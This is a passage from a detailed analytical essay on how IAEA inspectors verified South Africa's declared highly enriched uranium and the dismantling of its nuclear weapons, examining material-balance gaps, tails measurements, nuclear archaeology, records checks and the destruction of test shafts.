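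A review of old records could have helped because a single average assay for the tails hides variation over time, and inspectors could have used the logs to find when the average was wrong. If about 30,000 kg of tails, roughly a year's output, had a true assay of 0.55% and the books assumed 0.45%, the tails would contain an extra 30 kg of U-235. The start-ups left even more room for correction. Cochran deducted 95 kg for them, about as much as the whole gap, but he had to guess that figure without knowing, for example, how much uranium the operators had recovered after the 1979 accident. The inspectors had the logs for those months. The IAEA's reference to shutdown periods suggests that some of the clarifications came from those logs, though the agency does not say so.

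Any uranium found in waste or old equipment would also have narrowed the gap. This is the most convincing kind of explanation because inspectors can measure the uranium, and it is stronger than a revised account of the 1983 tails assay. The AEC supplied the clarifications and knew which ones would help it, so it had little reason to volunteer any that widened the gap. The inspectors may well have looked for those themselves, but outsiders can't tell without a list of the changes.

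None of this work was necessary by the AEC's own standard, since a discrepancy of 100 kg was already "consistent" with a margin of 526 kg. The team still spent another year on it, which suggests that they were not satisfied with that margin.

SIPRI (2023) describes the verification of South Africa's nuclear material as complicated but well within the ability of the IAEA's professional accountants. That seems a fair judgement of the accountants, but what they could achieve depended on what the AEC had measured. If a cylinder was not weighed properly in 1982, they could not go back and redo the measurement.

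### Whether better measurements would have closed the gap

The AEC maintained that the missing U-235 was "in the tails". If the true average assay of the tails was 0.48% instead of 0.456%, they would contain roughly another 90 kg of U-235, enough to roughly close the gap. This correction is only about a third of the AEC's own standard deviation.

Cochran wrote that, from a purely statistical standpoint, the discrepancy "could just as readily increase as decrease", whereas the AEC was treating the uncertainty as if it could only reduce the gap. A careful new measurement might just as well have found an average of 0.43%, which would have roughly doubled the gap to nearly 200 kg.

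The operating records fitted the declared production, so an inspector who found them persuasive had some reason to expect that a new measurement of the tails would come out higher than the old ones. Cochran is right if the old measurements are the only evidence considered, and his objection is best understood as a warning against counting a higher result before anyone had obtained it.

A new measurement was worth making because it could widen the gap as well as narrow it. As the measurement improved, the gap should shrink towards zero if South Africa had declared everything, but settle at about 99 kg if it had hidden two cores and left their tails among the rest. An uncertainty of 263 kg was too large to distinguish these cases. If the uncertainty were ten times smaller, they would be almost four standard deviations apart. Inspectors would have to know the average assay of the tails to about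 0.007 percentage points to reduce the two-standard-deviation margin to a single core, and to about 0.003 to reduce it to one significant quantity.

South Africa had offered to make a more accurate measurement, and Cochran suggested that the United States might take up the offer. The offer counts slightly in the government's favour, since a government hiding two cores would have risked discovery by making it. It would count for more if South Africa had offered to let somebody else choose the samples.

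Cochran concluded that only South Africa knew for sure whether the missing uranium was in the tails or hidden away. This may overstate what South Africa knew. Officials would presumably have known whether they had hidden any HEU, but if they had not, they could say no better than Cochran exactly where the difference lay, because nobody had measured the tails properly.

### Later estimates of the total

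More than twenty years later, Albright published a breakdown of the plant's HEU that gives figures for much of what Cochran had to infer. South Africa stated in 1991 that the Y plant had produced and used about 921 kg of HEU. The corresponding entries in Albright's breakdown add up to the same total, of which 647 kg is U-235. Cochran's estimate was close, at 662 kg.

The two figures agree a little more closely than they should, because they cover different things. Cochran left out the fuel for Safari-1, and Albright includes it. Albright also counts 169 kg of HEU that the AEC assigned to blending with less enriched uranium for power-reactor fuel, so "on hand" was not quite the right description. With the Safari-1 fuel included, Cochran's calculation gives an expected total of 794 kg of U-235, which is 147 kg more than the 1991 figure. Stumpf's remark implied a smaller gap, of less than 105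 kg.

Cochran's assumptions could easily account for the excess, so it does not mean that Stumpf was hiding something. Cochran's uncertainty about the start-ups alone is about 41 kg. He may also have allowed for too little LEU. The Institute for Science and International Security's *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994) mentions that the Y plant made LEU for blending as well as for test fuel, but Cochran counted only the test fuel. Each tonne of 3.25% LEU that he missed would make his HEU figure about 26 kg of U-235 too high, so two or three missed tonnes would be enough to reconcile his figure with Stumpf's.

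Albright's own total, 993 kg of HEU containing 677 kg of U-235, is higher by 72 kg of HEU. The additional material includes recalculated quantities and uranium in scrap, powders, filters and cold traps, which are chilled vessels that freeze uranium hexafluoride out of a gas stream. South Africa had not listed this material in its initial declaration, and added it before 1994 or 1995. It contains 30 kg of U-235, about a third of the gap that Cochran inferred. If all of it was in the account by September 1993, it would explain a good part of the IAEA's "substantial reduction", but Albright does not date the additions precisely enough to show that it was.

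These additions may also explain an apparent mistake in Heinonen's 2014 account for the Belfer Center, which mentions previously unreported HEU from the weapons. Some unreported material was added to the HEU account in those years, but Albright describes it as coming largely from residues of the enrichment process. Heinonen may have confused this material with HEU from the weapons.

Uranium in a filter had left the cascade as HEU but never reached a product cylinder, so the AEC's books could easily have missed it. Finding some of it made the AEC's explanation of the gap more believable, even though the AEC had said the uranium was in the tails. The discovery also showed that the initial report had a minor omission, of more than one significant quantity, without anyone having hidden a bomb.

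Albright's estimate cannot settle whether South Africa hid anything, because much of its information about the country's stocks in the early 1990s comes from South Africa's own statements. His total would omit any core left out of those statements. It also excludes the small amounts that inspectors later found in thousands of waste drums. The inspectors had to examine the drums, the cylinders and the physical paper of the logbooks for evidence that did not depend on the AEC's bookkeeping.

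## Checking the records against physical traces

Records can agree with one another without being true if the same organisation wrote them all. If an operator at the Y plant had entered too little HEU when filling a cylinder, the transfer papers and yearly accounts would have repeated the figure, and an inspector would have found them consistent. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland argued in *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993) that people who knew a plant very well could invent an entire operating history without contradictions. He suggested that they could, for example, record HEU as an amount of LEU that would have used the same feed and separative work.

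Suppose the AEC had falsely recorded the production of one 55 kg core as production of low-enriched uranium (LEU). The core took about 19 tonnes of natural uranium and 8,800 SWU. To match both figures, the false entry would have had to claim about 2.5 tonnes of 3.25% LEU and tails with an assay of about 0.34%. The real tails would have had an assay of 0.456%. The register would have been easy to alter, but changing the isotopic composition of 19 tonnes of uranium to match it would have taken an enrichment plant or a great deal of blending.

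### The age of the paper

The IAEA also tested the logbooks' age. Its published reports do not mention this, but Demetrius Perricos, the team leader, described it in the conversations recorded by PNNL. The IAEA gave samples of the paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, and they all found that the dates were right. Laboratories can date a document because paper fibres and ink ingredients change over the years.

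This makes it very unlikely that the AEC rewrote its logs after deciding to disarm, but it does not rule out a false entry written in 1983 with ink from that year. Rich Hooper, who assessed the enrichment plants, thought the records were genuine because, after reading them for a while, he came to recognise the individual habits of the people who had kept them. That is good evidence against a single forger, but an honest shift worker would still have recorded a wrong reading if the scale had been doctored.

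Hooper also told PNNL that he gave his own estimate of how much HEU the Y plant could have made before he learned how much South Africa had declared. Knowing the declared total could have biased his estimate, because he had to use judgement about the plant's losses. But he learned about those losses from AEC scientists, without whom he thought he would have had "no chance", and some of their colleagues knew the declared total.

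### What the inspectors measured

The IAEA team reported in 1992 that it had done a "large number" of destructive and non-destructive analyses of the plant's enriched and depleted uranium. In a non-destructive analysis, an inspector holds a detector against a container and works out the proportion of uranium-235 from the radiation. A destructive analysis uses up a small sample in a laboratory, where a mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by weight. This is slower than using a detector but much more accurate. Either method could confirm the highly enriched uranium that South Africa had declared, but could not show that the country had no more.

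The team also relied on samples for its finding that there was no sign of imported LEU in the plants' feed, but it did not explain which isotopes it had looked at. One suitable candidate is uranium-234 (U-234), which makes up about 54 parts per million of natural uranium. U-234 is lighter than U-235, so enrichment moves it out of the tails even faster. For a plant making HEU, Fetter's equations come down to roughly this:

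U-234 in tails = U-234 in feed × (Rt / Rf)^(5/3)

Rt and Rf are the ratios of U-235 to U-238 in the tails and the feed. A laboratory could easily tell natural feed from 3% LEU feed by measuring the U-234 in the tails. Tails of 0.456% U-235 should contain about 26 parts per million of U-234 if the feed was natural uranium, but only about 12 if it was 3% LEU, because the LEU has already been through one enrichment plant.

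The same test would have exposed operators who secretly fed the Y plant with LEU from the Z plant next door, which could have nearly tripled the Y plant's output of HEU. If they had discharged tails at the natural level of U-235 to save effort, the tails would have contained about 24 parts per million of U-234, compared with 54 in natural uranium. But the test works only on cylinders that inspectors sample, and the IAEA did not say how many it had sampled or from which years.

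### The cylinders and the drums

The tails were the largest source of error in the U-235 balance, so they were the obvious thing to measure again. The number of tails cylinders is uncertain. Cochran gives about 600, while Stumpf, who ran the AEC, wrote in 1995 of "more than 270". They may have counted different sets, or the AEC may have moved some of the material by 1995. Cochran's figure for the total tails implies an average of about 620 kg of uranium per cylinder if there were 600, or about 1,370 kg if there were 270.

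Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature, and Stumpf confirms that the AEC had not homogenised the layers in the cylinders, so an inspector would learn little about the bottom from a sample taken at the top. A gamma-ray detector likewise measures mainly the outer part of the contents, because uranium absorbs its own radiation. Neutrons penetrate further, but Fetter notes that their rate depends heavily on U-234, so an inspector would have to infer the amount of U-235 from another isotope.

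To measure the cylinders properly, inspectors would have had to weigh each one they chose, heat it under pressure until the contents melted and mixed, and draw off a liquid sample for the mass spectrometer. A random sample of cylinders would have been enough. If cylinders typically differ from the average assay by 0.1 percentage points, as Cochran's range of 0.2% to 0.6% roughly suggests, then sampling about 150 of 600 cylinders would give the average to within 0.007 points. That would reduce the margin of error in the balance to one South African core. Reducing it to the IAEA's significant quantity would take a sample of nearly 400. At one cylinder per working day, the smaller sample would take seven months and the larger more than a year and a half, and inspectors would be handling a pressurised, corrosive material in containers up to fifteen years old.

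That seems reasonable for settling whether two bombs' worth of uranium was missing, since the inspectors spent nearly two years on the investigation anyway. They would also have needed to check their instruments against known standards throughout.

The solid waste was harder to check. Thousands of drums on a hill at Pelindaba held filters, scrap and uranium deposits of various enrichments. Perricos recalled that a properly random selection might call for the last drum in the last row, which was hard to reach, and that there were cobras and pythons everywhere. His team settled for a rough estimate. This did little harm if the hard-to-reach drums were like the others, but anyone hiding HEU in the waste would presumably have put it in one of those drums.

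### What environmental samples could and could not show

Inspectors take environmental samples to look for traces of nuclear material left behind by accident. They wipe dust from a surface or collect soil, plants or water, and send the sample to a laboratory. A bulk analysis gives an average for the whole sample. In a particle analysis, technicians pick out single grains, some only a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure the isotopes in each.

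Published accounts differ on how useful these techniques were in South Africa. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), written for the US Congress, says the IAEA used them for "additional assurance" that all the material was accounted for. Kelley (2023) wrote in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that environmental sampling "played almost no role".

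The IAEA's own account is more consistent with Kelley's. Its 1992 report gave no laboratory results for the samples from Pelindaba and Vastrap. The samples may still have contributed to its conclusion about Vastrap, since a nuclear test would have left radioactive debris. In August 1993 inspectors sampled armour plates that Armscor had shot at with uranium projectiles at Alkantpan, a firing range in the northern Cape. Kelley writes that the results are unknown.

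Sampling was poorly suited to the main question in South Africa, which was whether the declared total of HEU was right. It had been very effective in Iraq, where a grain of HEU in the dust on equipment was enough to disprove the innocent explanations officials had invented for it. At Pelindaba, South Africa had already declared hundreds of kilograms of HEU, so finding a grain on a bench could not help inspectors check the total. Sampling was more useful at places where South Africa had not declared any HEU, and inspectors did once unexpectedly find HEU at such a place.

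### The fragment from Potchefstroom

In 1985 the staff of Circle, Armscor's weapons works, built a small bunker on an artillery range near Potchefstroom, south-west of Johannesburg, to test explosives for an implosion weapon. Kelley calls it one of the few unknown sites the IAEA discovered during its 1993 visits.

In the most ambitious test, in 1990, engineers surrounded an aluminium ball weighing about 2.5 kg with explosive and detonated the explosive at six points at once. If the timing was right, the shock waves would leave six matching dents in the ball. Important visitors were watching when the explosion started a brush fire. Everyone fled, and nobody ever found the ball.

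The inspectors collected a piece of metal embedded at the site. They chose metal because soil naturally contains uranium, which makes soil samples nearly useless for this purpose. The laboratory found slight contamination with highly enriched uranium (HEU), which the inspectors had not expected from a test that supposedly used only aluminium and explosive.

The inspectors questioned the South Africans without revealing what they had found. The South Africans explained that Circle had machined the parts for the test on the same lathes it used for HEU. Kelley writes that this "adequately resolved the issue".

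The explanation is probably right. Circle had machined HEU for seven cores. Cutting metal sheds fine particles, and a laboratory can detect less than a billionth of a gram. The main alternative is that somebody had used HEU in a test. A uranium ball the size of the aluminium one would have weighed about 17 kg, nearly a third of a core, and blowing it up should have left much more than slight contamination on nearby metal. The way the inspectors asked also gives the explanation some support, since it is harder to invent a cover story without knowing what it needs to hide.

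The explanation is less well supported than Kelley's verdict implies. The South Africans knew that the inspectors had been collecting fragments at an undisclosed site, and could have guessed why. Kelley writes only that "hopefully" the questions were not leading. The inspectors could have tested the explanation by wiping the lathes and comparing the isotopes, or by analysing more fragments, but he mentions neither. The missing ball would have been the best evidence. Kelley also gives no figure for the amount or enrichment of the HEU.

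Even a perfect explanation of the traces would not have changed the uranium account, because they were far too small to matter in it. The episode showed how easily contamination spreads. Once a workshop has cut HEU, anything made there later may carry traces of it, so those traces are weak evidence of how the object was used afterwards.

### Nuclear archaeology

Fetter proposed "nuclear archaeology", which means reconstructing past production from physical evidence at the plants, and South Africa was one of the countries he had in mind. His paper appeared in the same year as the IAEA's main finding on South Africa, too late to guide the inspectors.

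Fetter's method works best on reactors that make plutonium. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Some of the reactor's neutrons also strike its permanent parts, where they turn traces of calcium and nickel into radioactive forms that last for a century or much longer. These build up in proportion to the total number of neutrons, so inspectors can estimate the reactor's total output from a sample of its graphite or steel. Fetter estimated that samples from several dozen points, combined with a computer model and the operating records, could verify plutonium production to within about 10%. The main ambiguity is that a reactor can also use its neutrons to make tritium.

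An enrichment plant's equipment holds no cumulative record of how much HEU it has produced. Its tubes and pumps are much the same after making a tonne as after making none. The product leaves the plant, but the depleted uranium, or tails, remains. If inspectors measure only the U-235 in the tails, they can't tell what the plant made. Fetter calculates that 1,000 kg of tails containing 0.2% U-235 could be left over from producing either 5.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel.

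U-234 helps separate these cases. A plant making HEU needs a longer cascade, which draws more U-234 out of the tails. For tails of 0.2% to 0.3%, Fetter found that the ratio of U-235 to U-234 is 10 to 12% higher after HEU production than after LEU production. The Y plant left more U-235 in its tails, which weakens the signal. At its average tails assay of 0.456%, Fetter's equations give a difference of only about 5%.

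A good mass spectrometer can easily measure a 5% difference, but the concentration of U-234 in natural uranium also differs from mine to mine, because water moving through rock disturbs the decay chain that produces it. Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, modelled a small plant like South Africa's and simulated thousands of tails samples to see how much this matters. If natural uranium varies only within the narrow range that one recent survey found, inspectors could always tell weapon-grade production from reactor-fuel production. With the wider range that chemists officially recognise, they would get about a quarter of the possible cases wrong in each direction.

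Sharp assumed tails of 0.2%. At 0.456%, the signal is smaller than even his narrow range, which spans nearly 6%. Inspectors at the Y plant would therefore have needed to know what uranium the plant was fed. Some of it was imported until 1979, and the rest could have come from any of more than twenty South African mines. The inspectors could have worked backwards from the declared HEU if they could match each batch to its tails.

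Knowing the feed would also allow inspectors to estimate quantities. Sharp calculates that if they measured the tails to 0.1%, they could work out the mass of 90% enriched product to within 13%. The Y plant made roughly 1,000 kg, so the error would be 130 kg, enough for more than two cores. Nearly all of this error comes from having to infer the product's enrichment. Where inspectors can measure the product directly, as in South Africa, they can calculate its U-235 much more closely from an ordinary material balance with well-measured tails. The 400 liquid samples would therefore have been more useful at the Y plant than the isotope measurement.

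Dating the tails would have shown when they were produced, which a balance cannot do. Uranium leaves a cascade free of its decay products, which then build up at a known rate. After ten years, a tonne of the Y plant's tails would contain only about 45 millionths of a gram of protactinium-231, one of the products Fetter suggests measuring. Sharp thinks laboratories could in principle date twenty-year-old tails to within about a week, but he concedes that nobody has a proven way to keep the decay products in a sample drawn from a cylinder.

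With dated cylinders, an inspector could compare the tails in the yard with the plant's operating record. If someone had spent ten months secretly making HEU for a core and then hidden the tails, the cylinder dates would have a ten-month gap. If the tails were still there, someone would have to explain why the plant had been running. However, the Y plant was officially shut from August 1979 to April 1980, so a gap in those months would not be evidence of hidden production. Dating would also miss anyone who skimmed a little HEU every month, because production would have continued without a break, and only an accurate material balance could detect the loss.

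South Africa is still about the easiest case, with one small plant, one main product and most of its tails in a yard. The United States fed more than half of the relevant tails from its plant at Paducah, Kentucky, back through its cascades, and Russia has also re-enriched old tails, so much of the evidence in both countries is gone. More recent proposals rely less on any single measurement and would combine samples from materials, waste and closed plants with simulations of a country's whole nuclear industry to find histories that fit all the evidence. In June 2021, VERTIC and the University of the Witwatersrand held a workshop on whether the verification in South Africa had provided "sufficient assurance".

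### The missing end of the cascade

Fetter and Sharp studied the tails, but the Y plant's machinery would also have held evidence, because uranium compounds had settled on its filters and inner surfaces for fifteen years. Each stage of a cascade works at its own enrichment, so a scraping from one stage shows roughly the enrichment of the uranium that passed through it, and scrapings from the top show how highly enriched the product became. Inspectors could not have calculated from the deposits how many kilograms the plant produced, but they could have used them to test the AEC's claims about how much HEU had stuck inside the plant, which was the easiest place in the account to hide a theft.

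When the plant closed in February 1990, the AEC immediately began dismantling its highly enriched end, and the separation units there were gone by the time the IAEA team visited.

The removal of the upper stages had little effect on estimates of the plant's capacity. A cascade does most of its separative work at low enrichments. In an ideal cascade with the Y plant's average tails, the stages above 20% account for only 3 to 4% of the separative work in making 90% HEU. Inspectors also didn't need the upper stages to prove that the plant could make HEU, since South Africa had admitted it. The more serious problem was that inspectors could no longer examine deposits where they had formed. A removed unit may still contain uranium, but an inspector then depends on a label or a log to know which stage it came from. The IAEA did not report where the units had gone or whether anyone had sampled them.

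The AEC removed the top of the cascade more than a year before South Africa joined the NPT, with no inspector present to record what was inside. This need not imply bad intent, since the AEC wanted the building for its laser project and doing so was a sensible way to stop making bomb material.

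## Verifying that the weapons had existed and were gone

The ingots in the vault at Pelindaba did not prove that South Africa had ever built a bomb. Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos write in *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud* that, before de Klerk's speech, the IAEA could have concluded from such a large stock of HEU that most of it had probably come from an abandoned weapons programme. A less likely explanation was that South Africa had made the HEU for a programme it gave up before building anything. De Klerk's admission that South Africa had built six bombs was not proof either, since the government might have built more.

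In spring 1993, while still accounting for South Africa's uranium, the IAEA took on a second task: finding out how many weapons there had been, tracing their highly enriched uranium, and checking that South Africa no longer had the means to make more. Inspectors made three visits, from 22 April to 4 May, 3 to 11 June and 9 to 13 August. About a dozen people went each time, and Kelley writes that most of them worked on the uranium. He later estimated that the weapons work took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds spent on the enrichment figures.

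The work was new to the IAEA. "We hadn't seen a nuclear weapon", Perricos recalls in the conversations PNNL recorded, though Kelley presumably had. The inspectors were there at South Africa's invitation. They could observe, report and recommend that South Africa destroy a component, but they could not order it to do so.

### Following the uranium to Circle and back

The uranium was the easiest part of the weapons to trace, because both organisations had kept accounts of it. The IAEA reported that Armscor's dismantling records for the HEU were detailed enough to match with the AEC's own books. A core should have left four entries: the AEC's shipment to Circle, Armscor's receipt, Armscor's record of taking the core out of the weapon, and the AEC's receipt of the ingots. Over the life of the programme, the quantities should satisfy

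HEU sent to Armscor = HEU returned to the AEC + losses in processing

If Armscor had kept one core, its returns would have been 55 kg short of the AEC's shipments. It could have hidden the gap only if someone at the AEC had altered the shipping records too. That was possible, since both bodies answered to the same government and had worked together on the dismantling. But the entries went back more than ten years, and most predated any plan to disarm.

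The team concluded that Armscor had returned all the HEU it received to the AEC by the time the safeguards agreement took effect, although the HEU on the fragment from Potchefstroom had evidently not been returned. The IAEA did not publish the total supplied or its figure for losses. If Armscor received the 478 kg that Albright later assigned to the weapons programme, a 1% loss in casting and machining would be about 5 kg, far less than the amount in a weapon's core.

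Circle had also processed enriched uranium for Safari-1's fuel, and this second flow of material could have hidden a diversion. For example, 10 kg of 90% enriched metal contains 9 kg of U-235, but if someone had recorded it as 45% enriched fuel material, half of that U-235 would have gone unrecorded. The team audited the fuel transfers separately and again found that everything had been returned.

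Neither Mouton's audit nor the later IAEA audit could detect HEU that the AEC had produced but never recorded as sent to Armscor. Only the work on the Y plant could address that possibility.

The audit also could not establish how many weapons Armscor had built. Seven cores of 55 kg account for 385 kg of Albright's 478 kg, leaving about 93 kg, enough for an eighth core. Scrap from machining and casting probably explains most of the difference, but inspectors could not tell scrap from a melted-down core by total weight alone. This did not matter for the uranium account, provided the metal came back. To check the number of weapons, the inspectors needed evidence about the other parts.

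### The missing accounts of ordinary uranium

The team found that the natural and depleted uranium Armscor returned after the programme ended agreed with summary records. However, nobody had recorded how much had been sent to Armscor, so the team could not check whether all of it had been returned.

The inspectors learned of one unrecorded use of depleted uranium by accident. At Somchem, an armaments plant near Cape Town where the AEC had done its first work on the gun, they found out that engineers had been trying out the metal in armour-piercing projectiles and in shaped charges, which are explosives that drive a metal liner through armour. The AEC had cast and machined the uranium. Kelley writes that higher authorities knew nothing about it, and that the news greatly embarrassed the Foreign Affairs and Armscor officials accompanying the team.

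The missing records of uranium transfers had little effect on the uranium balance, but they made the history of the weapons harder to verify. Engineers made dummy cores from this uranium, so the records would have provided an independent check on the number of tests and experimental devices.

### Logbooks, dismantling lists and serial numbers

Perricos told PNNL that his team began by asking what the pieces of a weapon were. South Africa had kept important parts from each bomb, including electronics, and records of what had gone into it. The parts were numbered, so the inspectors could take a physical inventory, as they would in a store of reactor fuel.

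Inspectors compared two sets of records with each other and with the surviving parts, many of which had been cut up or otherwise damaged. The build-history logbooks listed each part of a device as Armscor made it, and brief handwritten lists recorded what workers had removed when they took the deliverable weapons apart. If the logbook for one weapon included a certain switch, the same switch should appear on that weapon's dismantling list, and if it still existed, it should carry the recorded number. The IAEA reported that the numbers on the remaining parts were consistent with the records.

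A part whose number appeared in no logbook would have been a sign of an undeclared weapon. The inspectors reported no such parts, but South Africa had chosen which parts to keep. Anyone hiding an eighth weapon would have got rid of its parts and its box of papers together. Sequential numbering makes such a removal harder to hide, because a missing box leaves a gap. The IAEA did not say whether it had looked for gaps.

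The content of the logbooks is better evidence that they were genuine. Kelley found records of permanent design changes, along with a great many certificates for planned departures from the design and "concessions" for single parts that had missed a specification but were good enough to use. Manufacturers routinely accumulate such paperwork, but a forger would have had to invent hundreds of small mistakes and make them fit together. The dates also contradicted the official account of roughly one weapon a year. If officials had forged the logbooks to deceive the IAEA, they would presumably have made them agree with what Stumpf was saying.

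The comparison worked only for the deliverable weapons. For the 1979 demonstration device and the experimental devices, the logbooks covered construction, but no list showed what had become of the non-nuclear parts. Kelley's table of non-nuclear test devices has eighteen designations, of which only one, 306, became a weapon. At least some of the others contained a working gun barrel. A spare barrel is not dangerous without HEU, but the team could not confirm from the records that every gun South Africa had made was gone.

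### Sites and interviews

The inspectors also visited the places where South Africa had designed, built and stored the weapons. These included the vaults and workshops at Circle, the unfinished Advena laboratories next door, and a disused coal mine at Witbank that had held the first device until Circle was ready. The inspectors also saw a high-security vault that South Africa had built for nuclear weapons inside an ammunition depot at Roedtan.

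South Africa's own list of sites could not show that there were no others, so the team also used outside information. Before the visits, an American expert briefed the team in somewhat more detail than published sources gave. Baeckmann and colleagues say that the IAEA used information from member states to confirm that it had been to every site. One clue was an oddly shaped white truck that someone had noticed at Pelindaba, at Vastrap and at the headquarters of Kentron, the company that ran Circle for Armscor. The inspectors found the truck at Kentron and saw that it was a mobile photographic laboratory.

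The first meetings were tense. Most of the inspectors had come from Iraq, where they had grown used to lies and obstruction. At Circle, a French-speaking inspector all but accused his guides of lying when they said they brought electronics to one building for "burn-in". He took this to mean burning, which would obviously have been unsafe there, but the term means running new electronics for about a hundred hours to see whether they fail. Kelley recalls that relations improved within a day or two.

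The interviews deserve some caution. Baeckmann and colleagues report that when inspectors took samples at Vastrap and around Building 5000 in 1992, officials claimed not to know exactly what had gone on there. South African staff became more open only after their president admitted that the programme had existed. In 1993 they gave inspectors detailed briefings on it, including their plans for weapons they never built.

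Some answers were still rehearsed. When inspectors asked about the double flash of September 1979, senior officials replied several times, in almost the same words, that South Africa had never used information from any nuclear test in its weapons programme. This did not deny that South Africa had taken part in a test. In private, however, officials told Kelley that South Africa had not carried one out.

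Other answers were convincing because nobody would have rehearsed them. The engineer in charge of final assembly said it was important to bring the uranium pieces together slowly to avoid a criticality accident. Kelley explains that this is wrong, because speed makes no difference with a mass known to be subcritical. But it is the kind of mistake to expect from a mechanical engineer who had followed instructions from physicists he no longer worked with, which is how everyone described the arrangement between Armscor and the AEC.

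### Who was allowed to see the designs

Confirming that a device was a real weapon requires understanding its design. But the IAEA's statute forbids it to spread weapon designs, and most of its inspectors come from countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. An inspector from one of those countries who learned how South Africa's bomb worked would have gained the kind of knowledge that the NPT is meant to contain.

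The IAEA and South Africa agreed that Kelley, who had a US security clearance, would conduct every interview that involved design details. His colleagues inspected buildings, equipment and materials that did not reveal the design. They could also have the dates and timelines from the build records, but Kelley and the South Africans did not share the rest. In June a Russian contractor with a suitable clearance helped him with part of the assessment. Kelley considers the arrangement largely satisfactory, though he complains that some people from countries without nuclear weapons tried aggressively to get design information.

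His clearance also prevented him from telling the IAEA what he had seen, so he gave the Director General, Hans Blix, a statement of his findings without the design details. The IAEA therefore depended largely on one American's word about whether these had been workable weapons. The Russian's presence was some protection, since the United States and Russia had little reason to cover up each other's mistakes, but Kelley does not report whether the Russian reached a separate conclusion.

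Inspectors with security clearances also have obligations to their own governments. Blix told the team to keep member states out of the matter, but embassies in Vienna encouraged their nationals to talk, sometimes over dinner. After the first visit, Kelley sent the American ambassador a short note saying the work was going well. The American mission returned it and told him there was to be no correspondence on the subject.

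Perricos remembers the arrangement differently. He told PNNL that South Africa did not want weapons experts to see the design, but agreed that he could go through the records with one other person. The records were in Afrikaans, which he could not read, so he took Sven Thorstensen, a Norwegian colleague who had lived for years in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium and could follow it. With Blix's permission, the two spent about four days in a vault cross-checking everything.

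These accounts are compatible if Perricos and Thorstensen were matching part numbers while Kelley studied the design. Kelley confirms that a Norwegian inspector translated the gist of some documents, although he describes them as political papers. But the two tasks can't have been kept very separate. A certificate excusing a part that missed its specification normally states that specification, so anyone who read the build records for four days would probably have seen some of the weapon's dimensions. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so it seems likely that Blix relaxed the rule slightly because the only cleared inspector could not read the files.

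Kelley wants the IAEA to have a standby group of cleared inspectors, which it would have to recruit from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA explored another solution in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed "information barriers", machines that measure a secret object and show the inspector only the result of the check. The three parties declared the project a success but never used it, and they still judged the risk of design information leaking to inspectors from other states too great. Such a machine would have been little help in South Africa, because by 1993 there were no intact weapons left to measure.

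### What counted as destroyed

South Africa classified the non-nuclear parts by how much they revealed about the design. Its procedures called for workers to break sensitive parts down into raw material or harmless pieces, or destroy them by cutting and melting, and to detonate anything explosive. After seeing the results in April 1993, the inspectors decided they needed a definition of "destruction".

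The IAEA's definition set three tests for a destroyed part: nobody could measure it, nobody could recognise it, and rebuilding it would be no easier than making a new one. The definition joins the last test to the others with "or", so it is unclear whether a part had to pass all three or just one.

On a strict reading, South Africa had damaged but not destroyed the cut-up gun barrels that Kelley saw. They passed the third test because making a new barrel would probably have been easier than mending one, but they failed the other two because an engineer could still measure the pieces and see what they had been.

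The tungsten–copper parts posed a harder problem because workers had only stored them. They fitted around the HEU, so their inner surfaces would show the shape of the core. Yet in September 1993 the IAEA reported no indication of any remaining sensitive component that South Africa had not made useless or converted to peaceful work. No published account explains whether workers dealt with the parts after the inspectors complained or the team accepted them as raw material, though either may have happened.

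Destruction was an even less suitable test for the equipment, because the machine tools at Circle that had shaped HEU and explosives could also make many other things. Inspectors had destroyed such machines in Iraq, but in South Africa they agreed that Armscor would clean them and send them to other factories, where inspectors could check on them. The team suggested scrapping only a few specialised items, such as the cages that had carried people and cameras down the test shafts.

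Conversion to commercial use was not always reassuring. Armscor had made the tungsten–copper parts in a press built from a gun barrel, and later used the press to make electrodes for high-voltage switches. Kelley says it emerged afterwards that the same press had also made magnets for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and that Circle was producing such magnets in 1993.

### Filling the Kalahari shafts

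The IAEA and South Africa agreed that a test shaft at Vastrap would count as useless once restoring it was more difficult or expensive than building a new one. Armscor drew up a plan that included suggestions from the inspectors and started work in June 1993.

Perricos recalls that the air force had the wrong coordinates for the site and flew around looking for it, although it used the place as a firing range. South Africans had capped the deeper shaft with concrete, and birds and rodents had left tracks in it before it set. Kelley points out that the tracks worked as an accidental seal, because anyone who secretly broke the cap and poured a new one would have had to reproduce them, and photographs existed for comparison.

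The shafts were 391 and 215 metres deep and only 0.9 metres wide, so together they held almost 400 cubic metres, or roughly 600 tonnes, of sand. Workers had to truck the sand in from the town of Upington because the site lay in a nature reserve, where the rules did not allow them to dig up the surrounding dunes. The IAEA mentions practical difficulties at the start but does not explain them. Groundwater may have been one, since both shafts went well below the water table at about 120 metres.

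Workers finished filling the shafts between 26 and 30 July while IAEA inspectors watched. They poured in sand and scrap, including drums of cement, and cast plugs of reinforced concrete at several levels. Members of the team returned on 11 August and agreed that the shafts were useless.

After the shafts were plugged, a future South African government could still drill another, but the first had taken thirteen months, and foreign satellites could detect the work, as they had in 1977. This was a modest gain against the gun-type weapon, because that design did not need a test. The shafts would have been more useful to a government that wanted to develop an implosion weapon or demonstrate that it had a bomb.

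### Secrecy and evidence

The team had advised South Africa to destroy the archive after three months. Perricos told PNNL that the inspectors followed as large trucks carried the records into the desert, and everything was burned. South Africa had allowed no copies, for its own security, but he conceded that nobody could guarantee that none existed.

Kelley's 2023 list of lessons for future disarmament begins with "Do not destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible". His main complaint is that South Africa dismantled its weapons before the IAEA arrived, so the inspectors had to depend on circumstantial evidence. He also cites Iraq, where inspectors blew up a building and, when they later asked about it, were told by the Iraqis that they must have known what it was if they had blown it up.

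The 1993 advice did not strictly break this rule, since the team had examined the archive and allowed itself three more months for questions. But the analysis may not have been thorough. A few people did it in a few weeks, and one of the two men who spent four days in the vault could not read the language.

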